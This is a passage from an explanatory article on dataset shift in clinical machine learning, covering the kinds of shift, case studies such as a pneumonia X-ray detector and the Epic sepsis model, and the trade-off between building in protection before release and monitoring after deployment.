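# Dataset shift: preventing failures before deployment or detecting them with deployment data

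## Why models fail when deployment differs from training

Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and the distribution of the data the model receives in deployment. A hospital that installs a program for reading chest X-rays may have older patients than the hospitals that supplied the training images, different scanners, or doctors who order X-rays for different reasons. Any of these differences can make the program's predictions worse, often without a visible sign. Developers can guard against likely differences before release, or wait for deployment data and then correct, monitor or retrain the model.

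Here, an environment means the conditions that generate data at one place and time, such as one hospital in one year. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) noted in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* that modellers typically assume their training data represent the environment where the model will be used. This assumption fails when data collection favours some people over others, or when the population or working practices differ between training and deployment.

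### What a model learns and what a test set measures

A supervised model learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs some inputs X (the pixels of an X-ray, or a patient's age, heart rate and laboratory results) with an outcome Y (whether the patient had pneumonia). Training is a search for a function f whose predictions f(X) come close to the recorded outcomes. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each error, and the training procedure adjusts f until the average loss over the examples is small. The developers' real target is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, which has the name risk:

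R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here P is the distribution that produced the training data, and E_P is the average over it.

A model with millions of parameters can reach a low loss by memorising quirks of its training examples, which is called overfitting. To check for this, developers split the data into three parts. They fit the model on the first, choose its settings on the second, and measure its performance on the third, the test set. Because the test set isn't used to fit the model or choose its settings, the average loss on it is a fair estimate of R_P(f). A larger test set makes the estimate more precise.

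In deployment, the data come from some other distribution Q, and the hospital needs to know R_Q(f). The test set does not depend on Q, so ten times as many test images from the same source would give a more precise estimate of R_P(f) but no information about R_Q(f). Ordinary validation therefore misses dataset shift, even though it catches overfitting.

Training also favors patterns that reduce loss on the training data, whether or not those patterns will last. Suppose hospital staff use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds. Traces of the portable machine in an image then predict pneumonia, and a model that uses them has a lower loss than one that ignores them. Held-out images from the same hospital contain the same traces, so the shortcut also raises the test score. Neither the loss nor the test score depends on whether the next hospital uses its portable machines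 in the same way.

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcome splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Three of the standard terms are defined by which factor changes and which stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each.

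Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a model trained mostly on younger patients might be used in an older population. Even if age affects risk in the same way in both populations, the model may have learned that relation poorly for older patients because its training data included few of them.

Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia may be more common at one hospital than at another but look the same on X-rays at both. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 30% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, the probability that a patient with the shadow has it is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. If only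 1% have it at the second hospital, the probability is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. A model trained at the first hospital will therefore raise far too many alarms at the second.

Under concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes. A revised treatment protocol, for example, changes the likely outcome for the same patient. A new definition of the disease can also change this relationship. When the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed from the Sepsis-2 criteria to Sepsis-3, the emphasis shifted from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, so the same measurements could receive a different label.

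Policy shift is a change in how people make decisions, such as whom to test or treat, that changes the recorded data. It is a cause of dataset shift and can produce any of the statistical forms above. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with lung cancer screening. If a health service widens its screening from older smokers to a broader public, it will find some cancers earlier, before the patients have lost much weight. Weight loss then becomes a weaker sign of lung cancer in the records, even though the biology of the disease has not changed.

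Analysts who see only the data can easily mistake one cause of shift for another. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that works at its home hospital and fails at a second one. The investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there, so they apply a standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that produces different readings for the same patient. They should have calibrated the measurements instead. A change in P(Y|X) is just as ambiguous. The disease process may have changed, an unrecorded factor that affects both inputs and outcome may have become more common, or the hospital may now admit a different selection of patients. According to Butler and colleagues, several shifts usually occur at once in healthcare.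 Telling the causes apart requires knowledge of how the data arose, which can be written down as a causal graph.

### A pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

The best-known measurement of the problem in medical imaging comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained convolutional neural networks, then the usual type of model for images, on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data, and on both together. They split the patients from each of these two sources into separate groups for training (70%), tuning (10%) and testing (20%). They kept all the Indiana images for testing the pneumonia models.

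Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
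| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model did worse at Mount Sinai than on new NIH patients, and the Mount Sinai model did worse at NIH. Neither model's drop at Indiana was statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval around the 0.725 runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough that the drop could be real. The model trained on pooled data did clearly worse at Indiana, falling from 0.931 to 0.815.

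The pooled AUC of 0.931 is higher than the same model's AUC on Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) or NIH patients alone (0.733) because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. It appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. As a result, roughly three out of four of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC match a Mount Sinai patient who had pneumonia with an NIH patient who didn't, and a model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the image and ranked every patient by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital, which achieved an AUC of 0.861.

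A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, or 99.95%. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

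To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the effect, they assembled artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two systems, with the overall rate of pneumonia fixed at 5%. When the rate was 5% in both systems, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems (the internal score) and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. With those rates reversed, the scores were 0.849 and 0.683. The imbalance clearly inflated the internal score, but the evidence that it also makes a model worse elsewhere is weaker, because the intervals around the Indiana scores are wide and overlap.

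Dataset shift can also harm a model trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A change in which department uses which machine could therefore make a model's predictions worse, even at the hospital where it was trained.

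The study cannot establish how much each difference between the hospitals contributed. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labeling procedure also used a looser standard than the other two sources, counting an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The prevalence gap may therefore come partly from the patients and partly from what counted as pneumonia, a real example of the ambiguity described in the previous section.

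Other researchers soon found the same problem in CT scans of COVID-19 patients. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) reports an earlier experiment in which a model's accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. It also warns that when a dataset takes its sick and healthy patients from separate sources, a model can score very well by telling the sources apart.

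### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A pattern can hold in the data and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested machine learning for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. But another method, which expressed what it learned as readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

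The rule was true of the data because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it would have sent these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

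The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. They could also have repaired the neural network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. Their model added up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so that a doctor could inspect every part. It had the highest AUC of the methods they compared, 0.857 on 4,352 test patients, even though it contained the asthma pattern, a known and dangerous error. The test score did not reveal the error because asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as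 those in the training set.

The curves showed other suspicious patterns. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients get earlier and more aggressive treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, argues that the neural network of the 1990s had learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody noticed because the rule learner had no rules about them. Another curve assigned a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, apparently because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. That pattern would disappear as soon as a hospital began testing everybody, which would be a case of policy shift.

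Editing the curves is an appealing repair, but it depends on someone knowing that a pattern is wrong. Doctors knew this about the asthma pattern, but the researchers only suspected a problem with the chest pain pattern and called for further investigation before any change.

### When a model changes its own data

In the asthma case, the model itself would have caused the shift. It predicts what happens to patients under current practice, but hospitals introduce it to change that practice. Saria and Subbaswamy count such feedback loops among the causes of failure after deployment. A decision tool changes what people do, their new behaviour changes the data, and the new data may be used to train the next version.

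Some feedback loops undermine the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital has an alarm that works well at detecting a dangerous infection. Nurses and doctors treat the flagged patients early, and most of them recover. In the records, the vital signs that set off the alarm are now associated with good outcomes, so a new version trained on these records will assign such patients a lower risk and stop flagging them. The same thing happened in the asthma example, except that the doctors' own judgement, rather than an earlier model, prompted the treatment.

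In other feedback loops, a model's predictions affect the data in ways that seem to confirm them. Saria and Subbaswamy give the example of predictive policing, where software proposes areas for patrols. Officers record more offences where they patrol, and those records can lead the next version to rate the same areas as higher risk. In both kinds of loop, retraining on recent data can make the problem worse, although it is a natural response when the population has simply changed.

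### The Epic sepsis model

The cases so far come from research projects, but hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, an American company whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of the country's hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the alarm on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

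*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the study's alarm threshold, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

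The company had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the move to a new hospital does not explain the whole difference. Karandeep Singh, whose team tested the model there, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the official ones and discarded scores from after an intervention. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had measured something different. Later work gives better evidence that performance depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this first version gave AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83. A study of nine hospitals within one network, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic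 sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other conditions in very sick patients.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a second version that uses a different method and that hospitals can fit to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every one, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between hospitals remained, even though all four systems had tuned the model to their own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare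 in Atlanta needed 37. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss many more patients. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

The signs of sepsis can vary even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single hospital and found that 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. These percentages also depend on how many patients each service has. The machine-learning models still performed fairly stably, while scores with fixed rules lost accuracy, so a change in individual signs does not always make a model fail.

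Changing the definition of sepsis can change a model's measured performance even when the model and patients stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the definition the hospitals had used to train the model), 0.94 under the Medicare quality reporting criteria, and 0.85 under the public health surveillance criteria.

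Feedback complicates these figures further. Sepsis-3, as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, counts a patient as a case only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which can then make the alert count as a correct prediction. A large distortion is less likely because sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after the switch, and staff there had already worked with alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians during the test. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to do the same with both versions, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

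## Choosing between prevention and reaction

The choice between prevention and reaction depends first on which data the developers can get from the deployment environment, and when. Hospitals had records of their past patients, so they could fit Epic's second sepsis model to those records. A company that plans to sell a model to hospitals it has not yet identified has no such data.

### What data each course needs

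| Data from the deployment environment | What developers can do | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| None | Train a model to withstand the shifts they expect | Preventive or proactive methods, domain generalisation |
| Inputs without outcomes (unlabelled samples) | Compare these inputs with the training data and adjust the training | Domain adaptation |
| Inputs with outcomes (labelled samples) | Measure the model's error, then recalibrate or retrain it | Updating, retraining |
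| A continuing stream after release | Watch for failures, or adjust the model while it runs | Monitoring, test-time adaptation |

Developers without deployment data can still know a lot about the deployment environment. For example, they may know that doctors at different hospitals order a blood test for different reasons, and they can train a model that does not rely on who got the test. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls such methods domain generalisation, their usual name, and contrasts them with domain adaptation, which needs samples from the deployment distribution.

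Unlabelled samples, such as a new hospital's X-rays without the diagnoses, show how the inputs differ from the training inputs, but measuring how often the model is wrong requires outcomes. A specialist may have to spend time determining an outcome, or it may not be known until weeks after the prediction.

Butler and colleagues divide the methods differently. They call a solution adaptive if the model may use data after deployment to adjust itself, and non-adaptive if it receives no updates while in use. The two divisions do not match. For example, if developers adjust a model to one hospital's unlabelled X-rays and then freeze it, the method needs deployment data but the model is non-adaptive.

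### Two meanings of "reactive"

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, observed that most existing methods for dataset shift were reactive, meaning that they used unlabelled data from the deployment environment during training. The examples they cited, the oldest from 2000, either reweight training cases or look for features that carry over to the new environment. They proposed a proactive alternative, in which developers use knowledge of causes and effects to remove relationships that are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, added that a proactive method leaves the deployment environment unspecified.

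A reactive method in this sense can be applied entirely before release, although in ordinary speech a reaction comes after a failure. For example, a developer uses a reactive method if they receive unlabelled X-rays from a hospital in March, adjust the training and install the model in June.

Saria and Subbaswamy treat the response to failures separately. Their 2019 tutorial borrows three principles from reliability engineering, the discipline that engineers use to keep bridges and power stations working as intended:

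1. Failure prevention makes failures less likely, before and during training.
2. Failure identification and reliability monitoring find failures, and their causes, when they occur.
3. Maintenance repairs them.

Prevention in this scheme includes protecting against dataset shift, collecting data on neglected groups, checking the model's assumptions, and documenting the model's purpose and the shifts its developers considered. The tutorial's discussion of prevention also mentions reactive correction with unlabelled samples, as the approach that most earlier researchers had taken to shifts between environments.

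Finding a failure and repairing it are also separate decisions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) distinguishes monitoring from test-time adaptation because adapting the model is one of many possible responses to a monitor's alert. A hospital might instead switch the model off or recalibrate a faulty machine.

Here, "reactive" covers both correction and monitoring because both need deployment data, but the arguments against them differ. A lack of such data before release rules out early correction but not monitoring, which starts after release.

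### The argument for prevention

The case that Saria and Subbaswamy made with Peter Schulam, then also at Johns Hopkins University, comes down to five premises:

1. Models often run in environments that differ from the one that produced their training data.
2. Developers often cannot say which environments these will be. There may be many of them, and some do not exist yet.
3. Developers therefore cannot collect data from all of them before release.
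4. If they wait until release, a failing model can do harm before anyone detects the failure.
5. Developers can often tell beforehand which parts of the process that generates the data will vary.

They conclude that developers should train models whose predictions do not depend on the parts that will vary.

The pneumonia and sepsis models of the previous section support the opening premise that developers lack deployment data, but how much they lack depends on who they are. A company with hundreds of future customers cannot collect samples from all of them, while a hospital building a model for its own wards can use its existing records. Even the hospital has no data from next year, when it may change its scanners or its rules for ordering tests.

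Privacy law can make existing data unavailable. Butler and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a reason why adapting a model is not always feasible, since a retrained model may memorise personal information. Retraining also takes computing power, memory and time that a hospital may not have. A fixed model avoids these demands and creates no new privacy risk for the patients it is used on. These objections apply mainly to retraining. A hospital that compares predictions with outcomes inside its own systems, without changing the model, does not run the memorisation risk.

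The three authors mostly assume the premise about harm, noting that a failing model can hurt people in fields such as healthcare. The premise does not hold for every release, because a hospital can first run a model silently and collect deployment data before any prediction can affect care. Dutta and colleagues did this when they hid the sepsis scores from clinicians. However, a silent trial covers only the conditions during the months it runs, so the premise applies again to any later shift.

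The case for prevention depends largely on the claim that developers can foresee what will vary, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria support with an example. A model is to detect lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because smoking also leads to heart disease, but the records do not show who smokes. Without any data from the next hospital, a developer can work out that aspirin's effect on pain will be the same everywhere but the habit of prescribing it to smokers will vary.

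The developer cannot work out how much the next hospital's habits will differ. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore reject methods that protect against shifts only up to a size chosen beforehand, because the guarantee no longer holds for larger shifts. In safety-critical uses, they want a model that stays the same however much the prescribing policy changes. This protection covers shifts of any size, but only in the mechanisms that the developer has marked as likely to vary.

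### What waiting costs

To estimate the scale of the harm, suppose a shift raises a model's error rate from 10% to 20% of patients. The hospital scores 20 patients a day and learns each outcome 30 days later. How long does it take to notice the change?

The team needs enough outcomes to tell 20% from 10%. A standard formula appears in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance of an alarm if the error rate has doubled. These choices set the two constants, 1.645 and 1.282:

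N ≥ [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.2, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4. The expression inside the brackets comes to about 10.06, and its square to about 101.2, so the team needs 102 outcomes. At 20 patients a day, the hospital scores the 102nd patient on the sixth day after the shift, and that patient's outcome arrives on day 36. By the end of that day, the model has scored 720 patients and made about 144 errors, about 72 more than it would have made at the old rate. The handbook also gives a correction that adds 10 outcomes, but this does not change the date.

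Small changes to the example have large effects:

| Situation | Outcomes needed | Day of alarm | Patients scored | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises from 10% to 20%, 20 patients a day, outcomes after 30 days | 102 | 36 | 720 | 72 |
| The same, but outcomes arrive the same day | 102 | 6 | 120 | 12 |
| The same as the first row, but 200 patients a day | 102 | 31 | 6,200 | 620 |
| Error rises from 10% to 12%, 20 patients a day, outcomes after 30 days | 2,070 | 134 | 2,680 | 54 |

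In the first case, 30 of the 36 days pass before the first outcome arrives, so a better test could save at most a few days. At a busier hospital, the alarm comes five days sooner, but there are over eight times as many extra errors because the delay in outcomes does not shrink as the number of patients grows. The small shift in the last row does nearly as much damage as the large one because it goes unnoticed for much longer.

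Shifts that affect one group of patients take longer still to find. If the error rate doubles only in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, or two a day, a test on that group alone reaches 102 outcomes on day 81. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related requirement for systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough. A team needs 179 outcomes to have an 80% chance of certifying that the error rate on answered cases is at most 10% when the true rate is 5%. For the same assurance across fifty groups at once, it needs 450 outcomes from each group, or 13,407 from each if the true rate is 9%. Many hospitals would never collect that many for a small group of patients.

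The hospital figures are optimistic because they are for a single test on outcomes that all date from after the shift. In practice, a team does not know when the shift began, so its sample will include older outcomes that dilute the rise. If the team tests every day, it must also set a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. Feedback loops can also make the recorded outcomes misleading.

The example may be too pessimistic in another respect, because a team can monitor the inputs, which are available immediately, and staff may notice a gross failure within days. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a change in the inputs does not reveal how the model's performance has changed. The same visible shift can come from a change in the patients or from a fault in the preprocessing software that corrupts the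 inputs.

Prevention could avoid at most the 72 extra errors made before the alarm. It would avoid all of them only if the developers had foreseen this shift and if protecting against it did not reduce accuracy, and both conditions are disputable.

### No method works without assumptions

Prevention requires a model f with low risk R_Q(f) in an environment Q, given only data from the training environment P. In *Lecture 14* of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course on machine learning for healthcare, Kellis presents this problem as impossible. Unless something connects Q to P, every diagnosis in a new hospital could be the opposite of what one would predict from the training data, in which case a model that had learned those data better would do worse.

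Unlabelled data from the new environment do not remove the difficulty. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and examined three assumptions that might help it:

- The inputs are distributed similarly in both environments.
- Some single rule, from a limited set of rules that the learner considers, has a low error in both.
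- The relation of outcome to inputs is the same in both, which is covariate shift.

Earlier work showed that similar inputs and a shared good rule are enough together. The theorems establish that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

In one of their examples, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into tiny steps. The training inputs all fall on odd-numbered steps and have the label 0, while the deployment inputs all fall on even-numbered steps. The two sets interleave so finely that they are almost identical by the usual measure of distance. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so no labels can conflict. Yet the deployment labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner receives the same data in either case. Whatever rule it picks, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half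 the time in one of them, however much data of this kind it receives.

The same difficulty affects reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled deployment inputs. Covariate shift holds in the first task, where a learner that doesn't use the deployment inputs gets every deployment case wrong and reweighting brings the error close to zero. Covariate shift doesn't hold in the second, where the same learner makes no errors and reweighting drives the error towards 100%. No method can distinguish the two tasks using only the data available to the learner.

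These cases were designed to be as bad as possible, and diseases do not alternate between present and absent at neighbouring values of a blood test. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* proves that unlabelled data can help in some settings where stronger assumptions hold. Even under very strong assumptions, though, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

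The impossibility results count against a claim that prevention works in general, but they are not a reason to prefer correction with unlabelled data, which also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Preventive methods at least require developers to write their assumptions down. With enough labelled deployment data, a team can estimate R_Q(f) directly instead of relying on such assumptions, but these data are the last to arrive.

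### Shifts that nobody listed

Developers can protect a model only against changes they have thought of, and few had planned for the one hospitals faced in early 2020. According to Butler and colleagues, the medical coding system ICD-10 had no code for COVID-19 until April of that year, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. Someone listing likely shifts in 2018 might have included "new disease" but could hardly have predicted which inputs it would alter, or how.

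*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a Michigan Medicine article by Piatek, reports that the number of alerts from the Epic sepsis model jumped across four health systems after the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. A count of alerts does not distinguish false alarms from alerts for patients who were really sicker. The University of Michigan's hospital nevertheless judged the alerts spurious and turned the model off in April 2020, a reaction that did not require anyone to have predicted the cause.

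A list of expected shifts can also miss less dramatic ones. Changes in workflow, official targets or professional habits can matter as much as a new scanner, and may be hard to describe mathematically. Butler and colleagues, who favour causal methods, concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. They accept that being proactive requires specifying the expected shifts, but they also see a benefit in this because it lets clinicians put their knowledge into the model.

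An alarm based on errors has the advantage here because it responds to a rise in the error rate whatever the cause. This advantage doesn't extend to choosing a repair, since the team still has to find out what changed. The causal knowledge that prevention requires also helps with that.

### Paying for protection that may not be needed

A relationship that may fail elsewhere can still be informative in the training environment, so a model that excludes it will usually predict less well if nothing changes. In 2018, Subbaswamy and Saria reported that their models often did better in the new environment, despite losing some accuracy in the training environment.

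Dropping every unsafe input can leave a model that is stable but useless, as the lung cancer example shows. Aspirin use carries information about smoking, and so about cancer, but that information depends on local prescribing habits, so the developer drops aspirin. Chest pain then becomes unsafe too, because aspirin relieves it and a patient's pain therefore depends partly on the same habits. Without either input, the model can only give every patient the same average risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues designed their method to recover some of the lost information.

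Whether prevention is worth its drawbacks depends on how often shifts occur and how strong they are. Kellis notes that dataset shift does not always hurt performance. Butler and colleagues add that a weak shift may bias a model too little to justify replacing it with one that needs stronger assumptions.

Suppose that at the hospital from the earlier calculation, a protected model is wrong for 12% of patients both before and after a shift, while the ordinary model is wrong for 10% before it and 20% after it. At 20 patients a day, the protected model makes 0.4 more errors a day than the ordinary model does before the shift. Each shift adds 72 errors to the ordinary model's total if the team repairs it on the day of the alarm, so protection reduces total errors only if such shifts come more often than once every 180 days. If the repair takes another 30 days, each shift adds 60 more errors, and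 the threshold becomes once every 330 days. If nobody monitors the ordinary model, its error rate stays at 20% indefinitely, and a single shift can be enough to justify protection.

This comparison treats all errors as equal. A hospital that fears a short run of serious failures more than a slightly higher error rate all year might reasonably choose protection even when the ordinary model makes fewer errors in total.

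### Why prevention still needs monitoring

Saria and Subbaswamy present prevention as a complement to their other two principles, monitoring and maintenance. They state that a deployed system requires monitoring, and suggest checking each new input so that the system can withhold a prediction it has little basis for. They describe maintenance as a largely open problem. Developers lacked good ways to tell when a model needs an update, and an update can make the model forget what it had learned or set off a feedback loop.

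They repeated the point with Samuel Finlayson and others in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter advises hospital teams to set up protocols for monitoring and updating their systems, and explains how to recognise and mitigate particular kinds of shift. They were criticising a research field that had mostly assumed access to deployment data, so a hospital can accept their argument for prevention and still devote most of its effort to monitoring.

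### Questions that decide a case

- Can the developers get data from the place of use before release? If they can, and the law allows it, fitting or testing the model on those data may be simpler than guarding against every way the place could differ. A company with many unknown customers has more reason to invest in prevention.
- Can people who know the work name the mechanisms that are likely to change? Doctors can often say that test-ordering habits differ between hospitals. If nobody can name anything definite, a causal method has nothing to act on.
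- How soon do outcomes arrive, and how many? A model that predicts tomorrow's bed occupancy reveals its errors the next day. A model that predicts death within five years would do most of its damage before an outcome-based alarm could sound.
- What does an error do before anyone notices it? A missed infection can kill a patient, while staff can correct a badly planned rota the following week. The less reversible the harm, the weaker the case for waiting.
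- How much accuracy does protection cost if nothing changes? Developers can measure this before release by comparing the protected and ordinary models on an ordinary test set. They cannot measure the benefit in the same way, because it depends on shifts that have not happened.
- Who will act on an alarm? Monitoring protects patients only if someone has the authority to switch the model off and the means to repair it. A small clinic that buys a finished product may have neither, and then depends largely on what the developers built in before release.

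## Listing the likely shifts and checking a model against them

To prevent failures, developers first list what may change between the training environment and deployment, then check whether the model's predictions depend on anything on the list. The check requires a causal graph, a diagram of how the data arise. For a small problem, a person can do the whole check by hand.

### Where shifts come from

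Butler and colleagues group the sources of shift in healthcare into changes in the population, changes in how institutions treat and record that population, and changes in definitions. The groups overlap and do not cover every source, but they are meant to help a team think of shifts it might otherwise miss.

Populations differ in age, income and ethnicity, in how common or severe their diseases are, and in how easily people can see a doctor. A model trained on hospital admissions may give misleading risk estimates in general practice, because hospital patients are usually sicker and have often been referred by a family doctor.

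The middle group, which Butler and colleagues call exposure, selection and observation, covers which patients an institution admits, how it treats them and what it records. A model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic may later receive self-reported figures, which are less accurate. Two clinicians may score the same patient differently on the Glasgow coma scale, a rating of consciousness.

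A more sensitive test can change the records without changing anyone's health. Suppose four patients with early cancer survive 10, 9, 8 and 5 years, and two with advanced cancer survive 3 years and 1 year. A better scan would have shown that the patient who survived 5 years already had advanced cancer. Reclassifying that patient raises average survival from 8 to 9 years in the early group and from 2 to 3 years in the advanced group, although no one lives any longer.

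A change of definition alters what a record means, as the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 did. A model trained on Western medical data may also misread a local dialect or an unfamiliar way of describing symptoms.

A list of changes does not by itself show which predictions are at risk. In the aspirin example from the previous section, prescribing habits affected even a model that used only chest pain. A causal graph shows such connections.

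### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow, or edge, from each direct cause to its effect. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives an example in which income affects both diet and exercise, and both of these affect body weight:

- diet ← income → exercise
- diet → weight ← exercise

An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with everything else constant, would change the probabilities of B. A missing arrow is also an assumption, so leaving out an arrow from income to weight in this graph means assuming that income affects weight only through diet and exercise. The arrows cannot form a loop, which is why the full name is directed acyclic graph.

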